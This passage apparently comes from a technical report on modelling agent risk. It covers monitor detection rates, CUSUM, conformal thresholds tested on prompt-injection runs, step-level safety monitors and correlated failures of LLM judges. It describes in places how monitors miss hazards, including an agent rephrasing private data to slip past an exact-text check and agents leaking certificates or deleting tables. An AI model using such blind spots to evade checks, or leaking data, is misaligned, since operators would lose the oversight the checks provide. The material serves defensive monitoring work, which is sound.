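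Measured detection rates differ widely between types of hazard. In Dubey's tests, a Gemini model acting as a judge detected 55% of failures overall. It caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which the agent's context was corrupted. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. False beliefs in memory are more like plausible wrong values than explicit errors. A single average d would hide these differences in detection rates.

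An operator can look for blind spots by planting hazards in a sandbox and applying the check to each one several times as the run continues.

| | Same d for every hazard | 40% of hazards invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Caught on the first attempt | 30% | 30% |
| Caught on both of the first two attempts, if the hazard is left in place | 9% | 15% |
| Caught at least once in ten attempts | 97% | 60% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when repeated attempts share a hidden condition, the chance that at least one succeeds is never higher than the formula for independent attempts predicts, and the chance that all succeed is never lower. A large gap between the observed and predicted rates therefore suggests that the attempts are not independent.

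### Evidence that builds up slowly

Some hazards never produce a clear sign. A stored answer that has gone out of date may still be right most of the time, so one mistake proves little, although several close together suggest that something has changed. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up weak evidence of this kind. It keeps a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + score of observation t),

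and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The score is positive when an observation is more likely with the hazard than without it, and negative when the reverse is true. Ideally it is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, apply CUSUM to answers that an agent stores and reuses. If a stored answer is wrong 5% of the time while it is up to date and 25% of the time once it is stale, the ideal scores are close to +7 for a wrong answer and −1 for a right one. With a threshold of 12, five uses might go like this:

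| Use | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | +7 | 7 |
| 3 | Right | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | Right | −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Wrong | +7 | 12, alarm |

The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of right answers does not build up credit that would delay a later alarm. Zhou and colleagues studied counters without this floor, modeled on two existing memory systems, ExpeL and ACE. When the error rate rises from 5% to 25%, the chances that these counters never remove the stale answer are at least 89% and 50%, respectively.

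A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. The first two rows below follow from the scores above, and the last two are results from Zhou and colleagues.

| Average uses until a false alarm | Average uses needed to detect the change |
|---|---|
| 20 (alarm at the first wrong answer) | 4 |
| 146 (threshold of 12) | 10 |
| 160,000 | 41 |
| 3 million | 54 |

The delay grows slowly because false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises. But the alarm still has to come before the harm. If a stale answer has a 5% chance of causing an incident at each use, the incident comes before the alarm about 13% of the time when the alarm is raised at the first wrong answer, and about a third of the time when the threshold is 12. With an average delay of 41 uses, most such hazards would cause an incident before the alarm. The operator should therefore weigh the cost of false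 alarms against b rather than simply choose a very low false-alarm rate.

Badly chosen scores slow detection much more. If each wrong answer counts +1 and each right answer −1, a stale answer that is wrong 25% of the time loses half a point per use on average, so the total tends to stay near zero. In the two settings with the rarest false alarms, this rule took 5.7 and 13 times as long to detect the stale answer as the +7 and −1 scores. In one real case, a stored answer's accuracy fell from 100% to 37% after a fact changed. CUSUM with suitable scores removed it at the fourth verified use, after 29 stale answers. The ExpeL and ACE counters had not removed it by the end of the test, after 2,427 stale answers. Those tests relied on a verifier that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which many operators lack.

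*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing the threshold h. With log-ratio scores, setting h to the natural logarithm of γ keeps the average time until a false alarm at γ observations or more. The rule can be very conservative. For the threshold of 12 above, it guarantees an average of only about 15 uses, whereas the true average is 146.

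Both figures assume that successive observations are independent until something changes, but an agent's observations rarely are. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it. More practically, Dubey records the highest total reached in each of many healthy runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 5%, exceed it. Because the threshold is calculated from whole runs, it accounts for any dependence within them.

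That threshold is valid only for the agent it was calibrated on. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and detected failures no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model restored its performance.

Accumulating evidence across steps helps most when hazards last. Dubey compared a CUSUM monitor, which accumulates evidence, with one that judged each step separately, over 1,002 runs with planted failures. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the failure began, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The monitors also differed in how they scored each step, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap. In an external collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended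 within three steps of the failure's onset, and the CUSUM monitor detected only about 5% of the failures.

The same tradeoff applies within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates that any method would need at least about 1.3 tokens on average to detect the start of a made-up passage at a 1% false-alarm rate. A trained model that works like CUSUM needed 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector. These detectors' averages include only the passages they caught, so an operator would also need to know how many each one missed.

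### When the current state is not enough

In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In the three-state model, a hazard that appeared one cycle ago is therefore as likely to cause harm now as one that appeared fifty cycles ago. This is often false. A wrong delivery date does no harm until the delivery is due, and a published password may be in most danger in its first hours, before anyone has replaced it.

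The delays Wang and colleagues measured don't fit a constant b. In 88 failed runs, the time from a fault to the visible failure had a mean of 17.9 steps, a median of 5.5 and a maximum of 126. A constant b with that mean would give a median of about 12. Part of the mismatch comes from combining two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, whose median delays were 18 and 5 steps. The failure also often became visible only when the run ended, so the delays partly reflect run length.

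The usual fix is to add states. Suppose a hazard starts dormant, has a 0.1 probability of becoming active in each cycle, and once active has a 0.1 probability of causing harm in each cycle. The average delay before harm is 20 cycles, the same as with b = 0.05. But the chance of harm within three cycles is 3% instead of 14%, and a check with d = 0.3 in each cycle catches 96% of hazards before they cause harm instead of 90%. *Maintenance Policies When Deterioration Can be Observed by Inspections* uses several levels of deterioration in this way and attaches a cost to the time spent in each, which would suit a hazard that does some damage for as long as it lasts.

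Modelling blind spots also requires extra states. In the earlier example, the check catches 30% of hazards on its first attempt, 21% of the remaining ones on its second and 14% on its third. The rate falls even though the check has not changed, because invisible hazards make up a growing share of those that remain. Splitting the contaminated state into visible and invisible hazards, each with its own d, reproduces this decline. An operator who sees detection rates fall as hazards age should therefore compare the hazards caught early with those caught late before concluding that the check is getting worse.

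*Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers two tests of whether a chain has enough states. The first checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. The second compares the predicted and observed times until a run succeeds. On 15 simulated collections of runs in which the previous state mattered, the first test rejected the simple chain every time and the second never did. A model can therefore match the observed times to success and still be wrong about the steps in between, which matters to an operator who wants to know what a mid-run check would change. If a chain fails, the paper recommends dividing the data into more uniform groups, redefining the states or using a richer model. Its tests used simulated or controlled runs rather than raw agent logs.

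Each extra state also requires more data, because it adds probabilities to estimate. Ordinary logs don't show directly whether a run is clean or contaminated, so the operator has to label runs by tracing incidents back to their origins or by planting hazards in a sandbox. An operator with a few dozen traced hazards can probably support one extra state, which should represent the distinction that most affects the decision, such as whether a hazard is dormant or active, or whether it is visible or invisible.

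## Modelling harm that no single action causes

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a leak that builds up over several actions. An agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organization. The agent has permission for every action, as in the earlier example of a confidential file summarized on a public page, so the independent-action model gives an expected loss close to zero.

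Sequence-level harm is a loss that depends on which actions occur together, or in what order, when none of them would have caused it alone. For example, an agent might read a certificate and then leak it by sending it elsewhere. Reading the certificate leaves no fault for the operator to remove, unlike an exposed password, which the operator can remove before someone uses it. In most runs the agent will use the certificate for its task and send nothing. A check can detect the leak only as the agent begins to send the certificate, and only if the check takes into account that the agent read it earlier.

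### The same average, concentrated in a few actions

Linearity of expectation still holds when no single action causes the harm. The operator assigns the whole loss to the action that completes the sequence and uses the marginal probability of a leak at that action.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's emails follow a private read, and 5% of those carry private data. The marginal probability of a leak is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per email, the same as in the running example. If a leak costs $5,000, a $3 check that catches 80% of leaks saves an average of $2.00 per email, so checking every email costs more than it saves. The entire saving comes from emails that follow a private read, where the conditional hazard is 0.05 and each check saves an average of $200. Checking only those emails costs $0.03 per email sent and keeps the full $2.00 saving.

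The check also needs information about what happened before the email. If it receives the same evidence in a harmful run and a harmless one, it must stop both at the same rate. Yu and colleagues calculate what share of harmless runs it must then stop. Suppose a share p of runs would end in a leak, the check receives the same evidence in every run, and the operator wants leaks in no more than a share B of runs. The check must stop at least 1 − B/p of the harmless runs. If p is 25% and B is 10%, it must stop at least 60% of them.

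### A limit on harm per run

G-CARB is a check that gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the run before the first action whose score exceeds a threshold, θ. A separate harm ledger records whether any event on a fixed list has happened in the executed part of the run. In the certificate example, the ledger records a leak when the email goes out, but nothing when the agent reads the certificate. An entry stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage. A run counts as harmful if its ledger has at least one entry, and as harmless otherwise.

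Some other methods limit the share of actions that are harmful, but Yu and colleagues prove that this share can be small while harm per run is high. Suppose each run has 20 actions and 30% of runs end with a leak at the last action. Even in a run that leaks, only one action in 20 is harmful, so a check that keeps the harmful share at or below 5% can let every run finish, and 30% of runs will leak. Adding harmless actions to each run lowers the share further without preventing any leaks. A rate per action works in the baseline rule, which multiplies it by the loss and sums over actions, but it misleads an operator who compares it with a limit intended for whole runs.

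To choose the threshold, the operator takes n recorded runs in which no check intervened and works out where each candidate threshold would have stopped them. Let H(θ) be the number of runs in which the ledger would have registered harm before that point. The operator then picks the largest θ for which

(1 + H(θ)) / (n + 1) ≤ B.

With 492 recorded runs and a budget B of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 23 harmful runs. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next run as harmful, which makes the rule cautious when there are few records. With 99 runs, no threshold satisfies a budget below 1%, and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs.

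The rule comes from conformal risk control, a general method for setting thresholds from past cases. It guarantees that the chance of harm in the next run, averaged over possible sets of recorded runs and possible next runs, is at most the budget B. When the threshold is set from one particular set of recorded runs, the chance of harm can still exceed B.

The guarantee requires the recorded runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred was equally likely. The new run is then statistically no different from the recorded ones, so its average harm cannot exceed what the rule allows across all n + 1 runs. Actions within a run may depend on one another in any way, so the method suits sequences of actions. But a new version of the agent's model, a new kind of attack or a different mix of tasks breaks exchangeability. Warnings and retries cause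 a separate problem because they change what the agent does next, which runs recorded without them don't show. An operator who uses them has to record new runs with them switched on.

An operator who knows the average loss in a harmful run can multiply it by the budget to get a cap on expected cost. If that loss is $5,000, a 5% budget caps the expected loss at $250 per run. The guarantee covers only harm that the ledger can record.

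### What happened on 984 runs per model

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does a task for a user and the messages and files it reads may contain an attacker's instructions. They recorded 984 runs with each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They split each set in half at random 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure the result. The table gives averages over the splits. In its last column, the check limited harm per run and received a random selection of the earlier records.

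| Model and budget | Harmful share of actions, when the check limits that share | Harmful runs, same check | Harmful runs, no check | Harmful runs, when the check limits harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% |

Limiting the harmful share of actions met the budget every time, but in three of the four settings it left as many harmful runs as having no check. The proposition predicts this gap, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because that check was also given only the proposed action and none of the history.

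G-CARB also selects the history given to the check. It links records that share an identifier or an exact piece of text, and for an outgoing action it keeps only the records on a path from a private source to that action. This roughly halved the number of records scored at budgets of 5% and 10%. With Qwen2.5, the agent finished more tasks without being stopped than when the check had the full history, by 10 percentage points at the 5% budget and 3 at the 10% budget. With Qwen3, there was no difference at 5% and a gain of 8 points at 10%.

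A random selection of the same number of records did about as well, probably because of how the scoring rule works. It adds fixed weights, some of which apply whenever a private record is in view. An otherwise ordinary outgoing action scores 0.37 alone, 0.63 with an unrelated private record in view, and 0.99 when a private record is linked to it. Dropping records at random also removes many unrelated ones. The AgentDojo results therefore support giving this scoring rule fewer records, but they provide no evidence that tracing links is worth the effort.

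That evidence comes only from runs the researchers built for the test. In one set, 80 runs leaked a private record and 240 resembled them but leaked nothing. Every version of the check stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, while the check with the full history stopped a third of them and the one with random records stopped two-thirds. When the researchers removed both the identifiers and the exact text that linked the records, leaks became as common as they were with no check. An agent that paraphrases a private field could have the same effect. No one has independently checked the ledger's labels for errors.

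With a 5% budget and random records, the check stopped 51.5% of Qwen2.5's runs and cut harmful runs from 13.3% to 3.5%, or about five stops for each harmful run prevented. The share of tasks finished without a stop fell from 43.6% to 16.8%. At that rate, the check lowers expected cost only if a harmful run costs more than about five times as much as a stop.

### Predicting the violation several steps ahead

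G-CARB decides whether to allow the next action. An operator might prefer an earlier warning, with time for a person to review the run. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to provide one by estimating how likely a run is to end in a violation within the next few steps.

The model classifies each run by the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. That gives 60 combinations, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels, from safe to violated. For example, reading sensitive data makes a run mildly risky, and if the agent then sends something over the network and can't undo it, the run becomes a violation. The risk levels are the states of a Markov chain like the one for persistent hazards, and a run never leaves the "violated" state.

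The data are 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. Violations depended heavily on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild risk, 97% from elevated risk |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67%, depending on the state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% from any state |
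| Debugging code | 67 | 2 | Below 5% from any state |

Pooling the tasks is misleading. In the combined data, a mildly risky run has a 46% chance of a violation within five steps and a critically risky run has a 30% chance, because many of the mildly risky runs were communication tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain to each kind of task.

The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a violation for that kind of task passes a threshold. On 72 held-out test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model judging each step separately caught 53% of violations and flagged 38% of safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 58% and 47%.

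Those results look much better than the judge's, but the kind of task may account for all of the difference. A rule that ignored the agent's behavior and flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) in the 357 runs and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The test set had nearly the same mix of tasks and violations, so the rule should catch about 36 of its 38 violations and flag about 4 of its 34 safe runs, which is what the monitor did. Predictors of coding failures had the same weakness, scoring well by recognizing hard tasks. A fairer test would check whether the monitor can distinguish the 20 safe data-handling runs from the 80 with a violation.

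The labels record which tools the agent used but not what it wrote, so an email sent after the agent read customer records counts as a violation even if the agent removed every private detail. The 85% figure therefore can't be used as the probability of a leak without knowing how many such emails contain private data. The paper's statement that every agent will eventually violate safety follows from the model's design. In the model, a run's data exposure and tool level can never fall, and every state has some chance of leading to a violation, so a run that never ended would be certain to reach one.

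### The last step at which stopping helps

An early alarm gives a person time to act, but it also comes when less is known. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, mark three points in each unsafe run:

- the signal, the first step at which the risk is visible;
- the boundary, the step that breaks the policy;
- the last preventable step, after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm.

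In the certificate example, the boundary and the last preventable step are both the email. They would differ if the agent queued the email to go out an hour later, because the operator could still cancel it after the agent had broken the policy.

StepSafe is a language model trained to time its interventions by these points. The training rewards it for letting the agent continue before the signal, asking a question between the signal and the boundary, and stopping the agent at the boundary or later. At the last preventable step, only stopping earns a reward.

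The smaller of its two versions first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one step earlier in 29.4%, and two or more steps early in 19.5%. In the other 21.3%, it intervened too late or not at all. It also intervened in a fifth of safe runs. Two older monitors that judge whole runs, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, missed 8.2% and 4.7% of unsafe runs across the five benchmarks, but they flagged 59% and 65% of the safe ones. These tests replayed recorded runs, so they do not show whether a question would have changed what the agent did.

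### Pricing a sequence with an event tree

An event tree starts from a first event and branches at each later stage according to whether that stage happens. The modeler gives each branch a probability that assumes everything before it on the path has happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the whole sequence, and multiplying that chance by the sequence's loss gives its expected cost.

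Suppose an agent reads a private record in 10% of runs, copies a private field into a note in 10%, and emails a note outside in 10%. A leak requires all three. If the stages are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

But an agent that has read the record is more likely to copy from it, and an agent that has written the note is more likely to send it. If those conditional probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the chance is

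0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04.

At $5,000 per leak, the expected loss is $5 per run in the independent case and $200 in the linked one. A check with d = 0.8 could save at most $4 and $160 per run, respectively. One $3 check per run would pay for itself in either case, but half an hour of a reviewer's time, at $30, would pay for itself only if the stages are linked.

Both results are possible when each stage occurs in 10% of runs, so an operator who measured only those rates would know just that between 0% and 10% of runs leak.

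The operator can also use the tree to quantify the effects of stopping at different points. In the linked case, stopping the run at any of the points below would prevent every leak, but the effect on harmless work would vary greatly.

| The operator stops the run whenever the agent is about to | Runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that would have leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Read a private record | 10% | 40% |
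| Copy a field, having read the record | 5% | 80% |
| Email a note outside, whatever came before | 10% | 40% |
| Email a note outside, having read and copied | 4% | 100% |

Waiting until the email and judging it together with its history avoids every false stop. Judging the email without its history is no more selective than stopping the agent at the first read. But if the check misses the email, there is no later check to catch it, so an operator with an unreliable check may want to add one at the copying stage.

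### When a stage depends on several things

A tree becomes unwieldy when a stage depends on several conditions. A Bayesian network handles this with a diagram in which arrows run from each condition to whatever it influences. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the conditions that point to it. For example, whether the agent emails the note might depend on what the note contains, whether the task names an outside recipient, and whether there is a planted instruction to send it. If each condition is yes-or-no, the table has eight entries for three conditions and 1,024 for ten.

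The network also lets the operator revise every probability after observing one event. In the linked example, 4% of runs leak. When the agent is about to email a note outside, which happens in 10% of runs, the chance that the email completes a leak rises to 0.04/0.1, or 40%.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) see this ability to make later stages depend on earlier ones as a main advantage over simpler models. They also note that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent an attacker and a defender who keep reacting to each other. A modeler can get around this by copying the network once per time step, but must then estimate many more probabilities.

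### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers have used these tools mostly to estimate how much AI helps attackers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts by the probability that the whole chain of events succeeds and by the harm if it does. The probabilities without AI come from historical rates, case studies and incident reports. To estimate the effect of AI, they ask experts how likely a step is to succeed if a given benchmark task is the hardest one the attacker's model can solve. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them into a distribution of losses.

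To keep the chain simple, this method avoids steps whose outcome would change which steps come next. It suits an attacker who must complete a fixed list of steps, but is less suited to an agent, whose next action usually depends on what it has just seen.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack and represents the baseline risk as a Bayesian network. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts supplied a large number of estimates. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower. Current AI raised the estimated risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

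According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A language model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection, so an expert who underestimates one ability will tend to underestimate the other. Such correlations can substantially change the estimated risk even if the outcome of one stage doesn't affect the others. Suppose each of three stages has a success probability of either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal likelihood. If the three probabilities are independent, the expected chance of completing the sequence is 0.001. If all three are high or low together, it is (0.05³ + 0.15³)/2 = 0.00175, which is 75% higher.

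An operator of agents has an easier task than someone forecasting cyber attacks, because the operator can measure from the agent's logs how often one action follows another. In 1,000 runs of the linked example, about 100 would include a private read, about 50 of those would also include a copy, and about 40 of those 50 would also include an email. The estimated probability that an email follows the copy is then 40/50 = 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the runs are independent.

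Splitting the sequence into stages is most useful when complete leaks are rare. If the conditional probabilities were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, only one run in 20,000 would leak, and the log would probably contain no examples. But the operator could start a few hundred sandbox runs with the private field already in the note and count how often the agent sends it. These runs have to start from situations like those in which real agents reach that stage, or the product will be wrong even if each factor is measured accurately.

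In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) try to calculate a risk score directly from a description of how an agent fails. The modeler writes down one path, such as a corrupted record that misleads a bank's agent, gets past a delayed review and reaches a customer. The score is the product of five factors, including the frequency of the threat and the severity of the outcome, divided by the effectiveness of the controls, K. The most useful part is K, which is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. Both chances are calculated from a model with states, so 1 − 1/K corresponds to the detection rate d in the baseline rule. For the bank's agent, K is 1.339, which gives a d of about 0.25.

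The scores do not help with a decision about cost. The bank's agent scores 966,412 and a warehouse robot 2,563,283, but both scores use default inputs, and Karim and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated to money or physical loss. The framework also treats the five factors as independent and covers one path at a time. If two paths share a step, a check on that step reduces the risk of both, but an operator who scores each path separately will not see the combined benefit.

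### The objection from systems theory

Some safety engineers reject modelling accidents as chains of events. Nancy Leveson, who developed the best-known alternative, argues that accidents in complex systems often happen even when every part works as intended. The cause is then how the parts interact, which a list of events leaves out. Her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure to keep the system within safe limits. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues for applying STPA to advanced AI.

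An STPA analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each harmful case.

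Asking these questions about a reviewer who approves emails reveals problems that the event tree above omits. The system may never ask the reviewer about a note because the note looks internal. The reviewer may approve an email without being able to see where its text came from, or reject an email that has already been sent. An approval meant for one email may remain in force for the rest of the run.

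Feedback is the most serious problem for an expected-cost model, because adding a check can change the probabilities that justified it. Suppose a check blocks 80% of leaks by looking for the exact text of private fields, but in half of the blocked cases the agent rephrases the field to finish its task and the new version gets through. The effective detection rate is then 40%, and the saving in the linked example falls from $160 per run to $80. This rephrasing would not appear in logs recorded before the check was added.

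Some evidence suggests that the method finds real problems. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Google itself judged afterwards that fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but the method was not compared with another.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of these problems is. It defines a hazard by what would happen under the worst conditions, so a list of hazards does not show which ones justify a $3 check. The baseline rule needs a probability, though a rough one is often enough. In the running example, the operator only has to know whether the chance of harm is above or below the break-even point of 0.00075.

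Jackson and colleagues add that numbers without a scenario tend to reflect whatever data are available. A sensible order is therefore to use STPA to find the interactions, add the important ones to the tree or network, and then estimate their probabilities with the check in place. Where those estimates are poor, Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models. Two models may give very different annual losses but still rank the safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all an operator with a limited budget needs.

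## Modelling causes shared by several actions or several checks

Two incidents can happen in the same run without one causing the other. Suppose an operator mistakenly tells an agent that a database is a disposable test copy, and the agent deletes one table at action 30 and another at action 90. Preventing the first deletion would leave the second just as likely, because the agent would still be acting on the false information. That information is a common cause, a single fault or condition that makes several actions or several checks fail together. A flaw in the model or an overly broad permission can have the same effect.

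In the running example, suppose 1% of runs start with a bad instruction that gives each of the 200 actions a 5% chance of an incident, and the other runs have no incidents. The average is still 0.0005 per action and the expected loss is still $500 per run, so a $3 check on every action still costs more than it saves. But a single check of the instructions that catches 80% of the bad ones would save $400 per run. In a bad run, the first incident comes after about 20 actions on average, so ending the run there would prevent about nine more incidents and $45,000 in losses.

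A cause shared by several checks, by contrast, changes the expected loss directly, because the chance that a hazard gets past all of them equals the product of their miss rates only if they miss independently.

### The common-shock model and the beta factor

The nuclear industry led the work on this problem. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling such failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In the same year, Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for redundant safety systems, in which several components do the same job so that the system still works if one fails.

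Applied to checks, the model assumes that a shared cause makes every check miss a given hazard with probability g. Otherwise, each check misses it independently with probability u. If m = 1 − d is the overall miss rate of one check, then

m = g + (1 − g)·u

β = g/m

chance that all k checks miss = g + (1 − g)·uᵏ.

The beta factor, β, is the share of a check's misses that come from the shared cause. As the operator adds checks, the last term shrinks toward zero, so the chance that all of them miss falls toward g but never below it.

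Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin had published a more general common-shock model in 1967, for components that fail over time. Shocks that disable only component A arrive at rate a, those that disable only B arrive at rate b, and those that disable both arrive at rate c. The chance that both components still work at time t is e^(−(a + b + c)t), and β for component A is c/(a + c). This model suits events such as a software update that breaks two checks on the same day.

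The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component or none. With ten checks, a faulty update might disable only three. The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, allows for this with a separate number for each size of failure:

αₖ = failure events that involved exactly k components ÷ all failure events.

In the binomial failure rate model, a shock gives each component the same chance of failing, as the bad instruction did for the 200 actions. These models need records of how many components failed each time, and few operators of agents have such records.

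### Two checks that each miss 10%

If two checks each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a β of about 0.46 for AI reviewers built on models from different companies. In that case g is 0.046 and u is about 0.057, so the chance that both checks miss is

0.046 + 0.954 × 0.057² = 0.049.

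The pair therefore misses 4.9% of hazards, nearly five times as many as the independent calculation gives. The second check catches 90% of hazards overall but only 51% of those the first one missed. Under this model, adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring the joint miss rate below 4.6%.

This difference can determine whether a second check is worth buying. In the running example, unchecked incidents cost $2.50 per action on average, and a first check with a 10% miss rate reduces that to 25 cents. Suppose a second check, run by a language model, costs 15 cents. It would save 22.5 cents if misses were independent, but only 12.7 cents if β is 0.46, so in that case the operator should not buy it. With the same β, a third check would save less than a cent.

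The beta factor matters even more when checks are highly reliable. If two checks each miss one hazard in 1,000 and fail independently, they both miss one in a million. With a β of 0.05, they both miss about 51 in a million.

### Where the figure of 0.46 comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander took their β from an experiment on grading by language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

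The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded 2.18 votes to two, which implies a correlation of 0.4375, and assumed that each reviewer misses 10% of faults. Those two numbers give a β of 0.46. Using the measured correlation instead would lower β only slightly, to 0.42. The assumed miss rate matters more, because the nine models were wrong about 32% of the time.

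At that error rate, the common-shock model gives a β of 0.49 and predicts that a shared cause would make all nine models wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on only 51. Even if a shared cause explained all 51, β could be no higher than 0.051/0.325, or about 0.16. The experiment therefore doesn't support a floor as high as the common-shock model implies.

The joint miss rate of 4.9% for two checks has better support because it depends only on the miss rate and the correlation, ρ:

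chance that both miss = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m) = 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09 = 0.049.

Kohli also found a correlation of 0.44 on an easier task, choosing the better of two responses, where the majority was right 92.7% of the time. The correlation seems to persist when errors are rarer. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe 4.6% as the largest floor consistent with the correlation between pairs. They call the transfer from judges to auditors indicative rather than established, and nobody has yet measured β for checks on agents.

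For comparison, they cite a β range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The range applies to programmable equipment of deliberately different designs, and engineers choose a value using a structured checklist. At the top of the range, two checks that each miss 10% would both miss the same 1.4%. A β of 0.46 is about nine times the top of the range, and the limit of 0.16 is about three times.

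### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. Redundancy had worked well for hardware, where parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this benefit does not automatically extend to design mistakes.

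In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program written separately from the same requirements fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million test cases each. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than independence predicted. They rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level.

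Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the particular problem used in their experiment. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some critics of misdescribing it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models make extra versions cheap to produce, so the question has become practical again.

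Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation in 1985 that requires no shared code and no contact between teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately tend to fail on the same ones. Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. If versions fail independently on each input, the chance that two of them fail together is the average of h², which is

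(average of h)² + variance of h.

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates.

The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose one hazard in five is hard to detect, and each check misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 10% of hazards and two checks both miss 5%, almost the same as in the common-shock model with a β of 0.46. But a third check catches half of the hazards that the first two miss, because no hazard is certain to get past every check. The table compares this case with the common-shock model and with a model in which difficulty varies smoothly. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the results for the smooth model.

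| Checks, each missing 10% | Independent | Common shock, β = 0.46 | One hazard in five is hard | Difficulty varies smoothly |
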